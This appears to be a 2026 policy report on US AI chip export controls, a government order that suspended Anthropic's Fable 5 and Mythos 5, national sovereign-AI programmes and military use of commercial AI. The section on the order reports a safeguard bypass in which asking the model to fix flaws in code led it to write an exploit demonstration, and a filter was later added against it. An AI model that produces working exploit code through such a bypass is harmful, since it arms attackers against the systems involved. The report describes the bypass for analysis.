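Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Anthropic and many advocates of tighter controls reply that the United States has a limited time to use its lead, and that selling chips to China shrinks it. Some add that a lead would let American companies slow down for safety. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia would like to sell to China and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

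Rhodium Group traces the disagreement to different expectations about recursive self-improvement. If it comes soon and gives the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, the next two years matter most. If its effects arrive gradually, the United States has more reason to care about who supplies China in the 2030s.

Its analysts tested the two policies by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the managed-access scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the US government ends chip smuggling and Chinese firms' remote access, and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version with slow growth in China's chip production and one with fast growth.

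| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement and slow growth in domestic chip output, Chinese firms would have 6% as much compute as the United States in 2030. Either quick growth or managed access to American compute would raise that to 20%, and both together would raise it to 33%. Managed access and faster growth in domestic chip output would therefore help China about equally, each adding 13 or 14 percentage points.

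If Huang is entirely right, strict enforcement makes China's chip industry succeed and managed access keeps it small. The US advantage in 2030 is then five times under either policy, but strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead until then. In these scenarios, selling access never leaves China with less compute than denying access does.

The case for selling has to rest on revenue and on keeping China dependent on American compute. At the same fivefold gap, the United States would have more leverage over a China with a small chip industry, which would rent most of its compute from American companies. Washington could watch how China used that compute or threaten to cut it off. With a large chip industry, China would not depend on the United States and could sell its chips to other countries. Someone who expects AI to remain important for decades could reasonably prefer a dependent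 China, while someone who expects the decisive moment to come in 2027 would want the twelvefold lead.

Beijing's instructions to avoid American chips suggest that it also sees the risk of dependence. Rented compute would be easier for Washington to withdraw than chips already in China. Managed access to American compute creates lasting dependence only if both Beijing and Washington allow Chinese companies to rely on it.

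The United States' lead in AI is also smaller than its lead in compute. If compute keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a fivefold advantage puts China about 21 months behind in compute, and a seventeenfold advantage puts it about 37 months behind. By Epoch AI's October shares, the United States already had about seven times as much compute as China, equivalent to more than two years of growth, yet the best Chinese models trail by only months. Distillation and more efficient training may explain some of the difference, and American companies also use a great deal of compute to serve customers. Chinese model developers still name compute as a core constraint, so denying them compute probably slows them, but by less than one would expect from the ratio.

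Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is more likely than either one, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. It also concludes that either policy requires Washington to end smuggling and unregulated rental first. Chinese companies have little reason to accept supervised American compute if they can get it without supervision.

### A response to controls, or an older plan?

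Beijing was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before October 2022, which weakens the strongest claim on Huang's side, that denying China chips causes self-reliance. Its largest programme for the chip industry dates from 2014 and 2015 and has received an estimated $150 billion of public money. The programme aimed for Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by the end of 2025, but they met about 30%.

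CSIS argues that the controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic tools, which the money had failed to do. Chipmakers had preferred foreign tools because they were better, and domestic suppliers had only 10–15% of the market before the controls tightened. That share rose well above this level once chipmakers feared losing their foreign suppliers. This plausibly explains why the same policy worked better after 2022, and it fits the finding that Chinese firms hit by the 2007 controls did more research.

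The timing is weaker evidence of the American controls' effect than it looks. Toolmakers that received subsidies in 2015 might have needed until 2023 to develop tools worth buying even without the controls. Many of the gains are in equipment for ordinary chips, and foreign companies could still supply that equipment. CSIS also mentions a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022, but the controls began that October, too late to explain most of the decline.

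A better test would compare types of tools that had similar targets and subsidies from Beijing, but only some of which the United States restricted. If the domestic share rose equally for restricted and unrestricted tools, Beijing's own policy would be the more likely cause, though fear of future controls could produce the same pattern. Researchers could reduce that problem by adding industries in which China also wanted self-reliance but had little reason to expect American restrictions. Purchase records would also help, because a chipmaker that switched suppliers within weeks of an American announcement was probably reacting to it, whereas one that switched after its provincial government gave it a quota probably was not.

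Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, which gives some evidence of how China responds when controls loosen. Some Chinese companies planned to run models on the H200, so they were still willing to depend on Nvidia, but their government discouraged them. By 2026, Beijing was pushing for self-reliance even when better foreign chips were on offer, though it may have been pushing so hard because the earlier controls gave it reason to expect another cutoff. Huang could therefore be right that the original controls sped up China's chip industry, and resuming sales might still do little to slow it down.

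## Cases in which access was withdrawn

Chinese companies had years to prepare for losing American technology, but Anthropic's customers had no warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and within hours nobody could use either model.

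### Why everyone lost access

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy, and that some companies' work stopped mid-task. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, so a second cloud provider didn't help. Anthropic's older models kept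 working, so most customers had a slightly worse fallback.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what caused the order. In the government's account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

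In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific reason. By the company's account, the technique at issue was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which is beyond the reach of a US order.

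If that is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Reproducing one demonstration also does not show what a persistent attacker could have obtained from Fable 5 with the same method.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

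Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale is based on how much a bypass helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The order therefore led to some shared safety work among American companies, but it also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

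### Was it legal?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company as soon as it receives the letter, without public consultation. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence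 for every foreign person.

The order also treated answering a foreign user's request as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The November rule on rented computing avoids this difficulty because it licenses the chips sent to a data centre.

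Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible because working attack code that Fable 5 wrote for a foreigner might itself count as controlled technology. This reasoning supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, even one that drafts a letter to a patient, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted.

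An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Now that the controls are gone, a court may see no need to rule, which would leave officials free to impose them again.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. This period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait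 longer.

The executive order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing. That disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore block Fable 5 without breaching the order's wording, even though the block had much the same effect as refusing a licence.

OpenAI soon faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June, it limited GPT-5.6, its new model, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July.

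*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the October Lawfare analysis, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made this case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. No single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Developers asked to volunteer may also feel pressure to agree because they know what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

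The White House disputes this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that one official told CNBC the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The evidence is also limited to two episodes, and in one of them OpenAI agreed to the delay. Conner's description would look wrong if a developer released a covered model without a review and the government did nothing. But a request from an official who can switch off a product is hard to refuse, and OpenAI received its request two weeks after Anthropic's order.

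The arrangement is in some ways worse for foreign customers than ordinary licensing because they cannot read the rules. The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that developers submit voluntarily and explicitly exempts open models once they are released.

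Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the government should have some power to act. Anthropic wants it to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of independent review.

### What customers and allies did next

President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick led talks on the sidelines of that month's G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions.

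Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The facts mostly support this. The government was worried about hacking, American users lost the models too, and there is no sign that Washington asked any ally for a concession. But American organisations were the first to regain access when officials began to restore Mythos 5. A European customer planning for the next interruption may also care more about how long it is likely to last than about Washington's motives.

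Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's view that the crackdown was the first time a government had blocked an AI model customers were already using, and probably not the last. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider.

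The evidence that customers switched is much weaker. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, writes that Chinese competitors gained ground, but many businesses were already moving to open-weight models because they were cheap. Comparing foreign and American customers might separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of price. Both groups lost Fable 5, but only the foreign customers learned that the US government was willing to single them out. If foreign customers have since moved to open-weight models faster than similar American companies, fear of another order is a likely reason.

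### Four cases from 2025

Suppliers and governments had already cut off, or threatened to cut off, other technologies in 2025. In the most openly coercive case, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued at the White House, and on 7 March it suspended Ukraine's accounts on a government portal for commercial satellite images. Many of the images came from the American company Maxar, but the US government had paid for them and controlled access to the portal. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. Washington agreed to end the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire.

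In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from them. Whether Microsoft or the court made that decision is still disputed. Although the sanctions targeted Khan, the court also learned from them that its office software depended on American law.

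Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block its major decisions, fearing that the owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers had no part in the dispute, but Honda had to cut production in North America within weeks. The low price of the chips had been a poor indicator of how much production depended on them.

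China threatened wider rare-earth controls in October 2025 but never fully carried them out. The new rule would have applied to many foreign-made products from 1 December, and officials would have reviewed case by case any licence applications involving the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response. Under the truce that followed, China suspended its rule for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed companies. The shortages that closed car plants in 2025 came from a narrower set of Chinese controls introduced in April, which the truce left in place.

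| Case | Who had the power, and under what law | Notice | Duration | Substitute | Change in purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images for Ukraine | US government, as the buyer of the images | Almost none | Less than a week | French intelligence, a Finnish radar satellite | European states bought more of their own satellite capacity, though Russia was also a reason |
| Prosecutor's email | US government, through sanctions law | Sanctions came first; date of cut-off unpublished | No known restoration | Proton | The court chose German open-source office software |
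| Nexperia | China, through export controls | None | About five weeks before broad exemptions | Stocks and other chipmakers | Carmakers sought second suppliers; the company's Dutch and Chinese halves split |
| October rare-earth rule | China, through export controls | Under eight weeks | Suspended before its main part began | Few outside China | More government money for mines, a trend that began earlier |
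| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, through export controls | None | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older or rival models | Not yet clear |

In most of these cases, the people who lost access could not have ended the dispute themselves. Carmakers could not settle the ownership of Nexperia, and customers could not fix Fable 5's safeguards, so their only useful preparation was a substitute that already worked. Ukraine was an exception because it could make a concession, which it did.

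Ending a restriction did not always restore supply either. The Netherlands suspended its order against Nexperia on 19 November 2025, but the dispute that had begun between the Dutch and Chinese governments continued within the company. The Dutch head office had already stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese plant, which began looking for wafers in China.

### Is one cutoff enough?

There is a reasonable case that these events are too rare and brief to matter. Millions of organisations use American cloud services without government interference, and the five cases above attracted attention because they were unusual. Suppliers and the government also have reasons to end an interruption quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could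 shake confidence in the whole American industry.

Access usually returned quickly, but most of these disputes were between governments that wanted something from each other and could make a deal. In the prosecutor's case there was no such deal, and access did not return. A war over Taiwan could last longer than nineteen days, and short trade disputes cannot show how long a cutoff would last in a war.

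The United States controlled GPS, on which much of the world relied, and could deny access to it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, China build BeiDou and Russia revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016, more than a decade after Europe committed to it. The lack of a visible change in purchases of AI models in the six months since the June order is therefore weak evidence that customers are unconcerned by it.

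One episode can reasonably change a purchasing decision. In a hypothetical case, a company would lose €50,000 for each day without its AI service. Before June 2026, it put the yearly chance of a 19-day cutoff at one in a thousand, an expected loss of €950 a year. A standby open-weight model that would prevent four fifths of the loss was worth only €760 a year, so the company sensibly did without one. After June, it raises its estimate to one in twenty. The expected loss rises to €47,500 a year, and the standby is worth up to €38,000 a year.

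The company has seen only one cutoff and may never see another, but it would now be justified in paying for a backup. It would still be wrong to spend millions a year on its own data centre and frontier model. An army that could lose a battle within a week without satellite images, or a government that expects a cutoff to last years, may have reason to spend much more than the company.

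## What national programmes to reduce dependence have achieved

Many governments began funding efforts to reduce their dependence well before June 2026. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts government-backed projects outside the United States and China to build AI infrastructure, models or datasets. It reports one such project in January 2023 and 184 by the middle of 2026, across 67 countries.

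These counts include projects that are still only plans. The European Union, India, the Gulf states and the United Kingdom have all made large promises, but they differ in what they have spent, what they have built and who uses it.

### The European Union

The EU has got furthest with its "AI factories", public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and smaller companies use them. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, has selected 19 of them. Its *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the money raised for the factories and their smaller branches at €2.6 billion. In January, EuroHPC JU had about 30,000 AI-capable chips in operation and another 27,000 on the way (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski put a single American data centre, Colossus 2, at about 550,000 chips.

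EuroHPC JU has granted computing time to 2,334 projects since 2021. That total includes non-AI scientific work, such as climate simulation, so it does not show how many AI developers used the machines. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (Króliński and Lemke, 2026) draws on interviews with ten Polish organisations, including five start-ups. It found demand for public computing in fields such as health care, defence and space. The start-ups wanted free computing if they could get it quickly, protect their data and move easily to a commercial cloud. Five start-ups are too few to show how large the demand is, and some of the AI factories had not opened yet.

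The EU also plans up to seven "gigafactories", each several times larger than the biggest AI factory, but has built none. In July 2026, it invited bids for a €30 billion programme, of which only about €1 billion was firmly committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The plan relies on more than €20 billion of private investment. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* puts the maximum EU contribution at €500 million for each of four sites and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, or €5 billion in all. Most of the public money would come from an EU budget that starts in 2028.

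Bidding for one part of the programme closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the other part to February 2027 to give governments time to settle their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It expects sites to start operating within 18 months of selection (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

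The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would use public purchasing to reduce dependence. It would sort cloud services into four levels, the lowest requiring infrastructure located in the EU and the highest requiring control of the whole supply chain, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that public buyers would have to weigh a bid's "Union added value" as well as its price.

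The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal in November, and it may change less than its title suggests. Warso and Irion estimate in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that about 70% of public-sector activity would fall under the lowest level. The assessment of dependence also leaves out hardware, where the EU is weakest. Many non-EU companies, by contrast, call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

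### India and the Gulf states

India's government set aside about $1.14 billion for its IndiaAI Mission, which pays for shared computing and helps private companies build models for Indian languages. By mid-2026, India had 11 projects in the CNAS count, more than any other country, and was one of the few countries with working programmes for computing, models and data. Companies launched two of the resulting models, Sarvam and Param2, around the time of a summit in Delhi in February. Woodward and Rogoyski report that health and education services use the Sarvam model. India still buys its AI chips abroad, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) paid for one of its new supercomputers.

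Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, argue that a country can waste money on one layer if another lags behind. In their model, data capacity D and computing capacity C each run from 0 to 1, and together they add

θ × D × C

to a country's control over its models, where θ measures how much the two reinforce each other. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a country doubles C from 0.4 to 0.8. Its control rises by 0.16 if D is 0.8, but only by 0.02 if D is 0.1. The formula is an assumption and not a finding. If it is roughly right, though, many governments have the balance wrong, because 80% of the projects that CNAS added in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure and 5% were for data.

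The Gulf states have spent far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The country has developed its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, and agreed with the United States on a framework for a data-centre campus that would draw five gigawatts. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans to spend over $100 billion towards a target of 2.2 gigawatts.

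Abu Dhabi's government already has a "sovereign AI cloud" running on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and operated by the American company Oracle. The data stay in the emirate, but the chips, the cloud software and much of the expertise are American, and the UAE had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A domestic data centre also needs defending, as Iran's drone strikes showed.

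### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is a much smaller market than the EU or India, and no British-owned company builds frontier models. The government committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Within a year of the plan's announcement, capacity had grown from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second), about halfway to the target. Most of that capacity is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

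In April 2026, the government also began investing £500 million in British AI companies. A group of firms is using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, due in late 2026. Britain's most distinctive asset is probably its ability to test other countries' models, as it did with Kimi K3, but that ability could not keep Fable 5 available to British users in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly a matter for diplomacy.

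| Programme | Largely under domestic control | Still foreign |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public supercomputers and the rules for using them | AI chips, most commercial cloud services |
| India | Language models, public datasets, access to subsidised computing | AI chips, some of the capital |
| Gulf states | Sites, energy, location of data, some models | AI chips, cloud software, export permission |
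| United Kingdom | Public supercomputers, model testing | AI chips, frontier models |

All four have gained some say over where AI runs and on whose data. None can make an advanced AI chip.

### What the Sovereign AI Index measures

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) lists projects and the companies behind them. It does not score countries, though governments and researchers often cite it as evidence of dependence. To be listed, a project needs documented government support, an explicit national purpose and a real investment in AI. Where the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by consensusdrift, who co-wrote the index.

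The measure of dependence is the share of projects with a foreign partner. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, counts as a partner any company whose technology a project could not do without, even without a formal agreement. It finds that 37% of infrastructure and model projects disclose no foreign partner. Four fifths of the rest, or about half of all these projects, disclose an American one.

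The 37% should not be treated as independent. A group led by SK Telecom built South Korea's large model A.X K1, and every partner listed in the model's entry is Korean. But according to the same entry, SK Telecom trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

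The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the April edition of the index to 37%. Countries may be relying more on their own companies, or new projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet. The index cannot distinguish between the two.

It also counts a small language dataset and a giant data centre as one project each. Adding up budgets instead would not help much, because the totals mix plans, contracts and money already spent. The entry for Abu Dhabi's cloud gives a budget of $3.54 billion. EuroHPC JU's estimates for a gigafactory imply €40,000–50,000 per chip, including the data centre. At that rate, 4,000 chips would cost about €200 million, so most of Abu Dhabi's budget must be for something else. CNAS grades the reliability of each entry but does not publish the grades, so readers cannot check whether the results hold without the less reliable entries.

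To measure dependency, a score would need to record how long each service could keep running after its main supplier left and how much a replacement would cost. A.X K1 would score well on running time, because SK Telecom already has the weights and the chips, but badly on replacement cost.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

Countries that cannot build every layer of AI infrastructure can buy a complete package from the United States. In April 2026, the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, under which American companies form consortia and compete for federal help in selling chips, cloud services, models and applications together. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes the programme's aim as shaping the world's AI standards, markets and rules. The buyer gets a working system quickly, but a package that ties the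 models to one cloud and one type of chip makes them harder to replace. Models would otherwise be the easiest layer to swap.

Washington may also ask for political commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to seek security measures, changes in what governments buy and limits on cooperation with China, as it did with the UAE. In February, CNAS (2026) attributed much of the interest in sovereign AI to unease about American policy, including the fear that Washington would change the rules or use other countries' dependence as leverage. The withdrawal of Fable 5 four months later must have strengthened that fear.

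Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain behind these packages, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India. Members help plan new supply chains and may get better access to investment. In return, they endorse a non-binding declaration on reducing risky dependencies and protecting sensitive technology, in practice mostly from China.

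China's offer is easier to accept because anyone can download its open-weight models. CNAS finds that national models in six countries use Chinese technology. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped to build Kazakhstan's model. Chinese companies also sell data centres and cloud services abroad, though China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much AI computing they can supply.

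A downloaded Chinese model comes with few conditions beyond its licence, but its users depend on the developer for the next version, and Beijing could restrict its release. A country that buys Chinese data centres needs Chinese parts and engineers for years, and may lose access to American chips. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries use the technology. Countries that join would be supporting a forum in which China would have a large say.

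A country can accept an offer from one power and still use the other's technology. The UAE accepted American limits on its cooperation with China, but a project there has still built on Qwen, a Chinese model. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) uses the experience of India and the UAE to argue that most countries cannot achieve complete sovereignty but need not depend on either the United States or China.

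### A layered strategy and what it costs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial protections, because each fails in different circumstances. A government would first negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce frontier models, including published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. These guarantees cost little, but a later administration can break them.

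The government would also run models domestically for its most sensitive work. It would store the weights of a good open-weight model on its own machines, because a download site can close as easily as a commercial service. It would regularly practise switching to that model. Neighbouring countries would share larger facilities that none could afford alone.

Running one copy of Kimi K3 domestically would cost an estimated €3 million, based on Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 AI chips at €40,000–50,000 per chip, including the data centre. A reserve of 2,000 chips could run 31 copies and would cost €80–100 million, which is within Woodward and Rogoyski's range of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Each chip would probably cost more at a small site than at a gigafactory.

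If the equipment lasts five years, it costs €16–20 million a year. EuroHPC JU's figures imply that each chip uses 1 to 2.5 kilowatts, so electricity at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour would add €3–7 million a year. With staff, the reserve might cost €30 million a year, or €3 per person in a country of 10 million.

The company in the earlier example put the yearly chance of a 19-day cutoff at one in twenty and expected its standby model to prevent four fifths of the loss. If a government makes the same assumptions, the reserve is worth €30 million a year when a day without AI would cost the country at least

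€30 million ÷ (0.05 × 19 × 0.8) ≈ €39 million

A loss that large is plausible if hospitals and benefit offices cannot work without AI, but less so if officials only use it to draft letters. The calculation also assumes that the reserve sits idle until a crisis. If the government used it every day for work that it would otherwise pay a cloud company €20 million a year to do, the net cost of the insurance would fall to €10 million, and the threshold to about €13 million a day.

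Sharing a facility with other countries lowers the cost per chip, but it protects each country less when all of them need it at once. A cutoff like the one in June would hit every member, so they would need to agree beforehand on who gets to use the machines first.

### Is "sovereign" AI just a new label?

Much of what companies sell as sovereign AI comes from the suppliers that governments are worried about. CNAS argues that a country that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud platforms only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. According to Warso and Irion, the second level of the EU's cloud proposal would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements that involve the largest American cloud companies.

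The objection is right about some risks. Keeping data in Abu Dhabi would not help if the US government ordered Oracle to stop running the service. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Such a product is therefore the wrong choice for a government that mainly wants to guard against American pressure.

The argument is less convincing when a local organisation runs the machines and stores open weights. A cutoff would then cause damage over years rather than overnight, as with the hospital's own server, and that delay is worth paying for. Governments can also use the contract to improve a foreign product, for example by requiring the supplier to train local staff and let them run the software if the supplier leaves.

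### Is duplication a waste of money?

Europe's plans have drawn particular criticism. Króliński and Lemke describe a dispute over whether private companies want enough public computing to justify the investment. The tender for the gigafactories makes governments anchor customers, which Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls "public money as guaranteed demand". Industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that skilled people will not move to where the machines are, so users need easy remote access.

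Supporters reply that spare capacity is a form of insurance, so the money is not necessarily wasted if a country never needs it. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although GPS was free. This is a good reason to have some spare capacity, but it does not establish how much. A 2,000-chip reserve protects essential services for about €100 million, whereas one gigafactory costs €4–5 billion. Most of the extra spending has to pay for itself through research and business use.

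Duplication is more valuable if it brings in new suppliers, and this is happening with models. About 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index now train a model from scratch. Most of these models are small and all are well behind the frontier, but some are good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino's adapted version of Apertus, a Swiss model, translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is free for anyone to use commercially, so South Korea's spending has given other countries another option.

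There is much less sign of new suppliers in chips, where they would help most. Gigafactories may reserve some of their purchases for European start-ups, but the Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure their hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. If all seven sites use American chips, Europe will have many more places to run AI, but the US government will still be able to stop all of them from expanding. To get a second source, European governments would probably have to buy local chips while those chips are still worse than Nvidia's. Chinese chipmakers did the same with domestic tools once they feared losing foreign ones.

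## Armed forces and security agencies that rely on commercial AI

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most public bodies to avoid relying on outsiders, but they too get their most capable AI from a few commercial companies. During the Cold War, American military contracts paid for early work on semiconductors, GPS and the internet, and civilian uses came later. Defence spending then fell, arms makers merged into a handful of large contractors, and commercial companies took the lead in computing. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, Chatham House, 2026) describes a fear in both American parties that China would make better military use of its technology companies than the United States did of its own.

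The Pentagon responded by making itself easier to do business with. It signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. In December 2025, it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million staff access to models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and xAI. Technology companies also became more willing to work with the military. In 2018, Google employees walked out over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google's parent company limited its involvement. By 2026, several large American technology companies were openly taking part in such work.

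China's armed forces also draw on commercial developers. The government expects private companies to help modernise the army, which has used DeepSeek's technology in experiments with autonomous drones.

### What defence money pays for

Bego cites estimates that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. All private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, though this figure may be partly a projection because its source is dated August 2025. The largest American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure that year. Defence investors therefore have little influence over the size of frontier models, but more over specialised products, such as software that helps a drone pilot lock on to a target despite jamming.

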